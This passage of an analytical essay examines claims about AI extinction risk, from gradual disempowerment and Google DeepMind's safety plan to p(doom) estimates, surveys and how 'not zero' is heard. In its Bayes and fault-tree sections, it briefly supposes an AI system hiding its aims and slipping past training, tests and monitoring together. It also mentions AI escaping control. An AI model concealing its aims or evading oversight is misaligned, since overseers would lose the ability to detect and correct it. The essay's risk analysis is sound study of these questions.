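So the case for extinction by this route is weaker than the case for loss of control, though many researchers still think it is strong enough to act on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the same month as RAND's study, warns that the default course of AI development has an "unacceptably high likelihood" of ending in human extinction. RAND's results can't settle that disagreement, because the team deliberately did not study whether an AI system would try to cause extinction.

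### Losing power gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a third route, in which no AI system seizes power and perhaps nobody intends harm. One of its co-authors, David Krueger, had the idea for the 2023 statement.

They start from the premise that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, administration and soldiers. People can also influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but much of that influence also comes from being needed, as with a strike, which achieves little if the employer can do without the strikers.

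AI could remove the dependence in a series of steps:

1. AI systems do more and more work better or more cheaply than people, and companies that insist on human workers and close human oversight lose business to those that don't.
2. Less of the economy's income goes to workers, so people have less to spend and businesses have less reason to supply what they want.
3. Governments raise more of their money from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens whose labour they no longer need.
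4. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.
5. People lose any real say over what happens to them, even if they still live comfortably.
6. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying the things that people need to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues call the comfortable version "relative disempowerment" and the deadly one "absolute disempowerment". The process could stop at relative disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. That would still be an existential catastrophe by their definition, because people would permanently lose the ability to direct their own future. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of the deadly version, in which people lose their jobs to AI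 and can no longer afford what they need to survive.

States and ideologies have done terrible things to people, but they needed living people to carry on, and those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI systems could do the work of the economy, the army and the civil service, a government could neglect its population indefinitely and still function.

The obvious objection is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, develops it at length. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include only the kind of feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies contain political movements, angry voters and people who refuse to use a technology they distrust. Any of these could slow the process down or send it in another direction. (Jedlička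 doesn't find this especially comforting, because he thinks the conflict over AI could be very disruptive in itself.)

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection and answer that resistance might fail because each system people could use to protect themselves would be under pressure from the others. Voters might want to protect jobs, for instance, while the companies replacing workers grew rich enough to sway the vote. That is a fair description of a difficulty, but it doesn't show that people would lose.

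Jedlička's objection is strongest against the final, deadly step, because hungry people have every reason to revolt. While people are still comfortable, they have less reason to, and they might gradually give up their influence in return for cheap goods and generous benefits. If they needed that influence later, they might have no way to get it back. In that case, a ban on replacing human soldiers and police would matter more than a protest movement thirty years afterwards.

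Even then, people who can't afford to buy food can sometimes grow it, and those in remote places depend little on the world economy. To kill everyone, disempowerment would have to deprive people of nearly all usable land, or damage the environment so badly that nobody could live off it. Kulveit and colleagues write that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", but they describe how people would lose power in much more detail than how everyone would then die.

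### What Google DeepMind planned for

Ibrahim's colleagues had written about existential harm well before her interview. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues, including the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, published a plan to address "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. They give existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples. A fatal crash by a self-driving car falls outside the definition, because human drivers cause such crashes regularly. They say that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which cases in between count as severe.

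For most risks, they favour releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear, much as Ibrahim described to Masters of Scale. They say this approach is not adequate for severe harm. They note that Manhattan Project scientists worried a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. Precautions against AI are harder to get right, because developers must choose them before they have clear evidence of what the dangerous systems will be like.

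The plan sorts the causes of harm into misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes by AI systems, and "structural" risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems with no single one at fault. It covers only misuse and misalignment in detail. To prevent misuse, Google DeepMind tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities and restricts access if it does. To address misalignment, it tries to train models well. It also tries to limit the damage if training fails, by monitoring each system and treating it like a potentially disloyal employee.

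Gradual disempowerment counts as a structural risk, so the plan leaves it out. Shah and colleagues argue that addressing such risks often requires new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't easily supply. They also leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Their plan covers systems that match or exceed 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they think people could oversee moderately more capable systems with AI's help.

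Shah and colleagues justify the delay by assuming that AI will not suddenly become far more capable without a large increase in computing power or research effort, so developers will see the next dangers coming. The assumption is reasonable, but developers could still have little time to respond. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research, and they rely on safety research speeding up in parallel.

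## What "not zero" says and what it leaves open

Anyone who thinks that AI could kill everyone by even one of these routes can truthfully call the odds "not zero". Ibrahim's answer doesn't reveal how likely she thinks extinction is, although Royle introduces it as revealing "just how likely she thinks that doomsday scenario actually is". It rules out only a probability of exactly zero, so someone who puts the odds at one in a billion or at 90 percent could give the same answer.

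In December 2023, the American software engineer Grady Booch compared the probability of an AI catastrophe to that of all the oxygen in his room spontaneously moving to a corner and suffocating him. He evidently meant that a catastrophe won't happen. But gas molecules move at random, so the oxygen could all end up in a corner, and even that probability is "not zero". If the corner fills an eighth of the room, each molecule is there an eighth of the time, and the probability of finding 100 molecules there together is (1/8)^100, or about 1 in 2 × 10^90. A real room holds more than 10^26 oxygen molecules, which makes the probability far smaller still.

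Booch's estimate is absurdly small but still above zero, so on a literal reading he agrees with Ibrahim. So does the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the odds at 99.99 percent, according to Axios. The investor Marc Andreessen disagrees with her, since he put the odds at 0 in 2024.

### Why careful people rarely say zero

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except statements that are true or false by logic, such as 2 + 2 = 4. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the Church of Scotland in August 1650 and begged its leaders to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley wanted people to leave a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change their minds.

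The reason for the rule lies in Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability a person should have after seeing some evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it is:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability the person gave to the hypothesis before the evidence came in. Suppose an engineer gives a prior of 0.1 percent to the hypothesis that a certain AI system is hiding its aims from its developers. The system then produces a worrying test result. Such a result would turn up 50 percent of the time if the hypothesis were true, and only 0.5 percent of the time if it were false, so it is 100 times likelier if the system is hiding something. The engineer's new probability is:

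0.5 × 0.001 ÷ (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.999) ≈ 0.091

The first result raised the engineer's estimate from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. A second, equally strong, independent result would raise it to about 91 percent. For a colleague who started from a prior of 0, the numerator is 0.5 × 0, so the estimate would stay at 0 even after a thousand such results.

So Ibrahim had good reason not to say "zero". But her answer is not very informative, since under Lindley's rule she should also say "not zero" about the chance that the moon is made of green cheese.

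The same test result would move someone who began at one in a billion to about one in ten million, and someone who began at 50 percent to 99 percent. Everyone's number rises, but everyone was above zero before and still is. Someone who believed only that the probability was "somewhere above zero" would therefore be as unable to learn from the evidence as someone who began at zero. Statisticians who work with ranges of probability instead of single numbers call a range that rules out nothing "vacuous", and "not zero" comes very close to that.

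Ibrahim presumably has some rough sense of how big the risk is. If she read that an AI system had escaped from its developers' control, she would probably worry more, and she could only do that if she already had such a sense. She may never have tried to turn it into a figure, or she may have a figure and prefer not to publish it.

### What listeners take from it

People rarely take an answer like "not zero" literally. If a nervous passenger asked whether the plane would crash and the pilot said the chance was "not zero", the passenger would be alarmed, although this is true of every flight.

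In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation expect one another to be relevant, to give as much information as is needed, and to say only what they have evidence for. Listeners use those expectations to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and Grice called this extra meaning an implicature. The pilot's reply is alarming because a pilot who thought the danger trivial would have no reason to mention it.

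One of Grice's examples closely fits Ibrahim's answer. Someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The traveller needs more than that, and the natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't know which town and won't make one up. Ibrahim also said less than Royle's readers would like, and she gave the same explanation herself when she said that the rest would be guessing.

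Her listeners can draw two other inferences. One is that the risk deserves attention, because she bothered to deny that it was zero. The other is that she doesn't think extinction is likely, because someone who did would normally say something stronger. Together they suggest a smallish chance that is still worth worrying about. Neither inference is certain, because a speaker can always cancel this kind of implication, for instance by adding that the chance of a meteorite hitting the building isn't zero either. Ibrahim added nothing like that. She went on to say that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk, so it is fair to assume she meant at least the first.

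Listeners may differ on how large a chance "not zero" implies. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's main intelligence estimates, described an early example of this problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

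Later experiments have found similar confusion. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked volunteers in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from the UN climate panel's reports conveyed. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90 percent and "very unlikely" for one below 10 percent. The volunteers generally chose numbers closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, so they thought unlikely events were more likely than the panel meant. Their answers were more accurate when the sentences also included the numerical range.

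The wording of a probability can also change what people decide, even when the probability is about the same. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999) asked people to imagine a friend with migraine who was considering a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only about a third did when they read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help. People translate both phrases into roughly 30 percent, but "some possibility" draws attention to the chance that something will happen, and "quite uncertain" to the chance that it won't.

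Neither experiment used the phrase "not zero", but it seems to belong with "some possibility" because both direct attention to the event happening. If Ibrahim had said extinction was "very unlikely", she might have meant exactly the same probability, but Fortune's headline would have been much less striking.

The phrase can also make a claim sound weaker than it is. In September 2026 Axios wrote that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. On the same day, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, had put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10 percent. "Non-zero" was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that it meant more than one in ten. The second article added that people inside a lab can use a figure like 10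 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as a safety alarm.

### Other answers she could have given

Several other answers sound similar to "not zero" but commit the speaker to different claims. This table shows which probabilities each answer allows, taking "negligible" to mean too small to worry about.

| Answer | Exactly 0 | One in a billion | 10 percent | 90 percent |
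|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not zero" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Negligible" | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| "Between 1 and 50 percent" | No | No | Yes | No |
| "I can't give any probability" | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

A chance can be both "not zero" and negligible, as in Booch's oxygen example. The entry for one in a billion is only "probably" because what counts as negligible depends on the stakes. People readily accept a one-in-a-billion chance of losing an umbrella, but might hesitate to accept the same chance of everyone dying.

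A range such as 1 to 50 percent is far more informative than "not zero", though it may look evasive because its top is 50 times its bottom. Someone who gives that range has rejected both Booch's view and Yampolskiy's, and has accepted that the risk is much greater than most people would tolerate from a bridge, without claiming to know it precisely.

Refusing to give any probability is the closest of the four to what Ibrahim did. But someone who refuses consistently can't rule out zero, and she ruled it out. Her position is that she knows the risk exists but doesn't know its size. This is coherent, just as a person can be sure that a drawer has some coins in it without knowing how many.

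### The same answer from Hassabis and Altman

Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until the day before Ibrahim's interview appeared, had been giving much the same answer for over two years. In February 2024 the hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, asked him for his p(doom). According to a listener's summary in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he replied that it was "nonsense to put a probability on it", but that he knew the risk was non-zero and worth debating and researching carefully. As evidence that nobody knows the probability, he pointed out that Hinton and LeCun disagree.

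Experts disagree about the risk, which is a good reason to be unsure, but an outsider can still make an estimate because the disagreement is evidence too. LeCun has put the risk below 0.01 percent and Hinton has put it at 10 to 20 percent. If an outsider gives Hinton's lower figure a tenth of the weight and LeCun's figure the rest, the average is still about 1 percent, nearly all of it from Hinton's figure. So a person who thinks both men's views deserve consideration, as Hassabis seems to, is committed to an estimate much higher than "non-zero" suggests.

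He went a step further in July 2025, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Fridman asked about the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, not specifically about extinction from AI, but Hassabis answered about AI. He said he had no number because one "would imply a level of precision that is not there", but that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". The risk is uncertain, he said, because nobody knows what the technology will be able to do, how fast it will take off or how controllable it will be. He concluded that research on the risks probably needed ten times the effort it was getting.

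The word that supports this conclusion is "non-negligible". It says something about size, and Ibrahim's printed answer has no counterpart to it.

False precision is a reasonable worry about a p(doom) of 12.7 percent, but much less so about a range or a round number. Hassabis uses both for other things that nobody can measure. At an Axios event in San Francisco in December 2025, he put AGI "like 5 to 10 years away" and said, as a guess, that one or two more big breakthroughs would probably be necessary (Axios, *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, 2025). In the Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) transcribed, he expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year. He also described its impact as ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster, and multiplied the two to get a hundred.

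It would be odd to allow guesses about how much good AI will do but not about how much harm. A defender could say, with some justification, that forecasts of AGI rest on visible trends and that nobody panics over a wrong date, but "ten times the Industrial Revolution" is no better founded than most people's p(doom).

Hassabis reportedly repeated his answer at the December event. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, an unsigned summary, has him calling the risk non-zero and exact percentages "nonsense because no one knows". The evidence for this wording is weak because Axios' own article on the conversation doesn't include the remark, though it closely resembles what he had said in 2024. TeamDay also has him saying that if the risk is non-zero, "you must put significant resources and attention on that". This follows only if the risk is also not negligible, a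 premise Hassabis had supplied to Fridman five months earlier. The chance of suffocating in Booch's room is non-zero too, and nobody should spend money on preventing it.

Speaking more generally at Stanford in 2026, he complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements when there was "just huge uncertainty". The uncertainty itself worried him, but he took it to mean that nothing was decided yet. His view is close to Ibrahim's remark that nobody can really predict a future state, and people at the top of the company may well talk to one another in these terms.

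Sam Altman of OpenAI gave a similar answer in October 2025 on the interview series MD MEETS, saying the risk was above zero and big enough to take seriously. That addition, like "non-negligible", implies something about what the speaker thinks people should do.

"Not zero" is an attractive answer for an executive because no outcome can refute it. Even if humanity survives, the risk may have been above zero. A specific number would also make headlines. The answer may still be sincere, and plenty of people with no commercial interest in AI give it too. Other executives, including Amodei and Musk, do give figures, so the job alone doesn't explain why Ibrahim gives none.

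### "That's the engineer in me"

Ibrahim's explanation was that she is an engineer. But engineers often estimate the odds of rare disasters, including ones that have never happened. One standard method is the fault tree, which engineers at Bell Laboratories devised in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Engineers start with the disaster and work backwards through the failures that could cause it, until they reach parts whose failure rates they can measure.

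Suppose a chemical tank overheats if its cooling stops. The cooling stops if both of its pumps fail, or if the single valve that serves them jams. From tests and maintenance records, the engineers know that each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year and that the valve has a 1 in 5,000 chance of jamming. (These numbers are invented.) They then calculate as follows:

1. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.
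2. Either branch is enough to stop the cooling, so they add the valve's 2 in 10,000.
3. The tank therefore has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of overheating in a year, although nobody has ever seen it happen.

The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. Suppose one pump failure in ten comes from something that stops both pumps at once, such as a flood or a bad batch of bearings. The chance of both failing is then a little over 1 in 1,000, and the estimate for the tank rises to about 13 in 10,000, more than four times the first estimate.

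Engineers have made this kind of mistake on a large scale. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study used fault trees to estimate the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. An official review three years later found the method valuable but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

A well-known dispute over such figures concerns the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He preferred to rely on the record of earlier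 rocket launches. A safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 of them and found that 121, about 1 in 25, had failed. Feynman thought special care could improve on that rate, but not by a factor of thousands.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011. The engineers' estimate had been roughly right, and the managers' had been off by a factor of more than a thousand. Both groups could truthfully have said the risk was "not zero", which would have hidden their disagreement.

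Feynman tells a story in his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988) that bears even more directly on Ibrahim's remark. He asked three engineers and their manager to write down the probability that an engine failure would spoil a flight. The engineers' answers all came to about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and that he judged reliability from past experience, quality control and engineering judgement. Feynman told him he had weaselled. Pressed for his confidence, the manager said 100 percent, then corrected himself to 100 percent "minus epsilon", meaning that the risk was not zero. When Feynman asked what epsilon was, the manager said 1 in 100,000.

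It would be unfair to conclude that Ibrahim weaselled like the manager in that room, who declined to give a number when the engineers did. The engineers had test firings, inspections and a long record of earlier rockets to go on. Feynman objected to the managers' figure because it had so little behind it, and the same objection could apply to a p(doom) invented by a Google executive. Axios reports that even Hinton, who does give a figure, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

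An engineer drawing a fault tree for extinction could use the five premises of the argument about a superintelligence as one branch, since all five have to be true. Their probabilities can be multiplied, provided each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. If each premise gets 50 percent, the result is about 3 percent. If each gets 80 percent, it is about 33 percent, and if each gets 10 percent, it is 1 in 100,000. Sensible people could differ this much over any of the premises, and the resulting answers are even further apart than NASA's. An engineer would normally settle such differences by testing the parts, but the parts here include systems that nobody has built.

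Past experience doesn't help much either. Engineers sometimes have to estimate a failure rate for a part that has never failed, and they can use an 18th-century formula of Pierre-Simon Laplace's. After n trials with s failures, it puts the chance of failure on the next trial at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For a valve that has passed 998 tests without failing, the formula gives 1 in 1,000. For AI, the answer depends on what counts as a trial. If each year since ChatGPT came out is a trial, there have been about four without an extinction, and the formula gives 1 in 6 for the next one. If each model release is a trial, and there have been 1,000 of them, it gives about 1 in 1,000. If each creation of a superintelligence is a trial, there have been none, and it gives one-half. None of these answers is useful, because the formula assumes that every trial is alike and that the person using it knows nothing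 else. The record also could not include an extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down.

The parts of the tree are also unlikely to fail independently. A developer might rely on training to give a system good aims, on tests to catch bad ones and on monitoring to catch whatever the tests miss. If these three safeguards each failed one time in ten, and did so independently, as pumps might, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But a system that was good at hiding its aims could use that skill to get past all three.

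Near misses are more useful. Before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on several flights, and managers took the safe landings as a sign that the damage was tolerable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. An engineer would record the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a near miss. It is some evidence of how often isolation fails, but not of how often such a failure would end in catastrophe.

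Researchers have begun to build quantitative models for smaller AI risks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study in which experts used AI systems' results on Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, to estimate probabilities in a scenario of harm. This provides one missing piece, a link between test performance and possible real-world harm, but the link still depends on expert judgement. That judgement can be checked against the long history of cyberattacks, but there is no such history for human extinction.

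Google DeepMind already tests its models for dangerous capabilities, so it has some of the measurements that such a risk estimate would use. An engineer there could draw a probability tree, give each branch a wide range, and mark which ranges came from tests and which from opinion. The total might range from far below 1 percent to well above 10 percent. It would still involve guessing, but other people could see each guess and dispute it separately.

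## The numbers other people give, and whether they are worth giving

Ibrahim wouldn't go beyond "not zero", but plenty of people who know AI well give figures, ranging from less than one in ten thousand to near certainty. They disagree, but they are also answering different questions, so the gap between two of their figures can be misleading.

### Who has said what

The table below lists some of the best-known estimates, oldest first. Nearly all of them come from interviews or social media posts, and the speakers seldom explained how they reached their numbers. Hubinger posted his on X in reply to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gives the wording. Amodei gave his to Axios a year earlier. The newest is from Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, who spoke at a summit in October 2026, according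 to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

| Speaker | Date | Estimate | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | May 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of human-level AI |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 20% | Most people die | Within ten years of powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Within ten years of powerful AI |
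| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None given |
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Undated | Over 95% | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | None given |
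| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | About 10% | AI kills everyone | About ten years |
| Alex Turner | October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years |

Legg's figure is the most interesting one to compare with Ibrahim's, because he co-founded the laboratory she works for. He gave it on LessWrong in 2011, the year after DeepMind began, though lists that circulate online date it to 2025. He said then that nobody had a good answer to the question, which is also Ibrahim's view, but he gave a range anyway.

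Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave more detailed estimates than most. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. *My views on "doom"* (2023) gives separate figures for AI takeover, for most people dying and for humanity spoiling its future in some way, because listeners kept confusing them. He told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 another without having learned anything new. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he described the risk in words instead of numbers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly and very soon. It is hard to tell from that phrase whether he had become more or less worried, although "very soon" suggests more.

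LeCun's figure is less exact than it looks. It usually appears with his remark that AI is less likely to wipe people out than an asteroid. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century, a hundredth of 0.01 percent. Axios reports that LeCun more recently called any guess a wild one and said that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which leaves room for a much higher number. He clearly thinks the danger is remote, but his figure is too rough to use in calculations.

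Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks everyone will almost certainly die if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Someone who agreed with him at 95 percent confidence, but thought governments had an even chance of stopping it from being built, would put the overall risk at 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48 percent. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave 50 percent in October 2026, also on the condition that superintelligence is built. People who quote such figures often leave out the condition.

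Bengio is one of the few who described the estimates behind his number, 20 percent. In 2023 he started from a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50 percent chance that AI, or people using it, would then attack humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25 percent. To get 20, he must also have thought there was at least a one-in-five chance that such an attack would fall short of catastrophe. Anyone who disagrees with him can point to the step they reject, which they couldn't do if he had given only the final number.

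The figures also aren't independent. In 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton on 10 to 20 percent. Fortune reported that a year later Hinton told an interviewer he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk". Treating these as two separate estimates probably counts one opinion twice. The people in the table also chose to give a figure, which someone who has never thought about the question, or finds it silly, is unlikely to do. The average of a list like this is therefore not the average view of the field.

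### Fortune's two figures

Royle follows Ibrahim's answer with two of these estimates. She writes that Hinton has put the odds of human extinction at 10 to 20 percent within three decades, and that Amodei said there is a 25 percent chance that the future "(i.e., our existence)" will go "really, really badly". Most readers would conclude that Amodei is more pessimistic.

Amodei's 25 percent doesn't show that he is more worried about extinction than Hinton. He was talking about things going very badly, which can happen in many ways that leave people alive. The words in brackets are Royle's, and they make Amodei's remark sound more like a claim about extinction. Amodei didn't break down his figure, but if he gave 5 percent to extinction, 10 to a permanent dictatorship and 10 to other disasters, he would be less worried about extinction than Hinton. A reader can infer only that his figure for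 extinction is 25 percent or less. He also set no time limit, while Hinton's figure covers only 30 years.

Neither number therefore makes a good benchmark for Ibrahim's answer. Hinton's comes closer, because it is at least about the same event.

Even Hinton's figure has varied, as have the outcome and the period it covers. In December 2024 he gave 10 to 20 percent for extinction within 30 years. In the April 2025 interview where he mentioned Musk, he gave 10 to 20 percent for AI taking over, which people might survive. In a public conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, he gave 20 percent for catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, the presenter raised the claim that the risk was more than 10 percent within ten years, and Hinton thought 10 percent was a not unreasonable figure for AI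 killing everyone. *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese site 凤凰网, relays Business Insider's report of this exchange but attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon. A month later Hinton again gave 10 to 20 percent for extinction, this time over the coming decades.

His number hardly moved as the event and the deadline changed. If he had been calculating, he should have rated takeover likelier than extinction, and 30 years riskier than ten. He acknowledged to Thompson that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". In 2024 he also said that his own impression was above 50 percent, and that he lowered it to 10 to 20 percent to allow for the opinions of people who disagree with him. He gave both estimates honestly, but they measure different things, and readers can't tell which one a headline is using.

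### Putting the figures on one scale

Estimates for the same event over different periods can be compared by turning them into yearly rates. If someone gives a probability p for an event within n years, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is:

1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Hubinger's 10 percent in ten years works out to 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent a year. Dividing 10 by 10 gives a slightly low answer because people only face the second year's risk if they survived the first. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent in 30 years works out to about 0.35 to 0.74 percent a year. Hubinger's estimate therefore implies more danger per year than the top of Hinton's range, even though its 10 percent matches the bottom. Turner's one in three over ten years works out to about 4 percent a year.

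At Hubinger's rate, the risk over 30 years would be 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 percent. He might well reject that figure, because hardly anyone thinks the risk is the same every year. Many people who worry about extinction expect most of the danger to come around the time somebody first builds superintelligence. On that view, the risk could be tiny in 2026 and enormous in one later year. If humanity survived that year, the risk might fall to almost nothing, so a person could say 10 percent for both ten years and 30. The conversion is useful for spotting bad comparisons, but not for forecasting.

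### What surveys have found

A survey avoids one fault of the table by asking many people the same question. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 they surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 replied, about 15 percent of those they approached. They asked several hundred of these respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent.

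A few high answers can pull a mean far above a median. Five people who answered 0, 1, 5, 15 and 51 percent would produce those two results. The typical researcher was therefore much less worried than the mean suggests, but a sizeable minority was very worried. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

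The wording of the questions affected the answers more than it should have. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, with no time limit, and the median was again 5 percent. They asked others about the same outcome arising specifically because people could not control AI, and the median was 10 percent, even though one way for the outcome to happen can't be more likely than the outcome itself. The answers about timing were even odder. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give a 50 percent chance of every occupation being fully automated until 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Evidently, people who know how to build AI systems don't have a settled probability in mind when they answer these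 questions.

Forecasters with a good record might do better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people who had forecast unusually accurately in scored tournaments. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports the results. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, not necessarily none, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The forecasts below are medians for the period up to 2100, and the expert forecasts come from specialists in the risk concerned.

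| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 8% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% |

The experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But they also thought extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely, so at least some of the gap has little to do with AI. Both groups thought AI roughly five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. That agreement may interest anyone who signed a statement putting AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war more than the dispute over absolute numbers does. The superforecasters did, however, think nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe.

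The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the two sides together. Participants argued for months, with prizes for being persuasive, but the gap barely closed. This suggests that the disagreement doesn't come from one side not having heard the other's case.

Both studies are dated, because the tournament ended before ChatGPT came out and the AI Impacts survey predates AI systems that can work on their own for hours. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions and found that the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had. One question asked when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students. Systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts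 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what actually happened, and the experts 24.6 percent.

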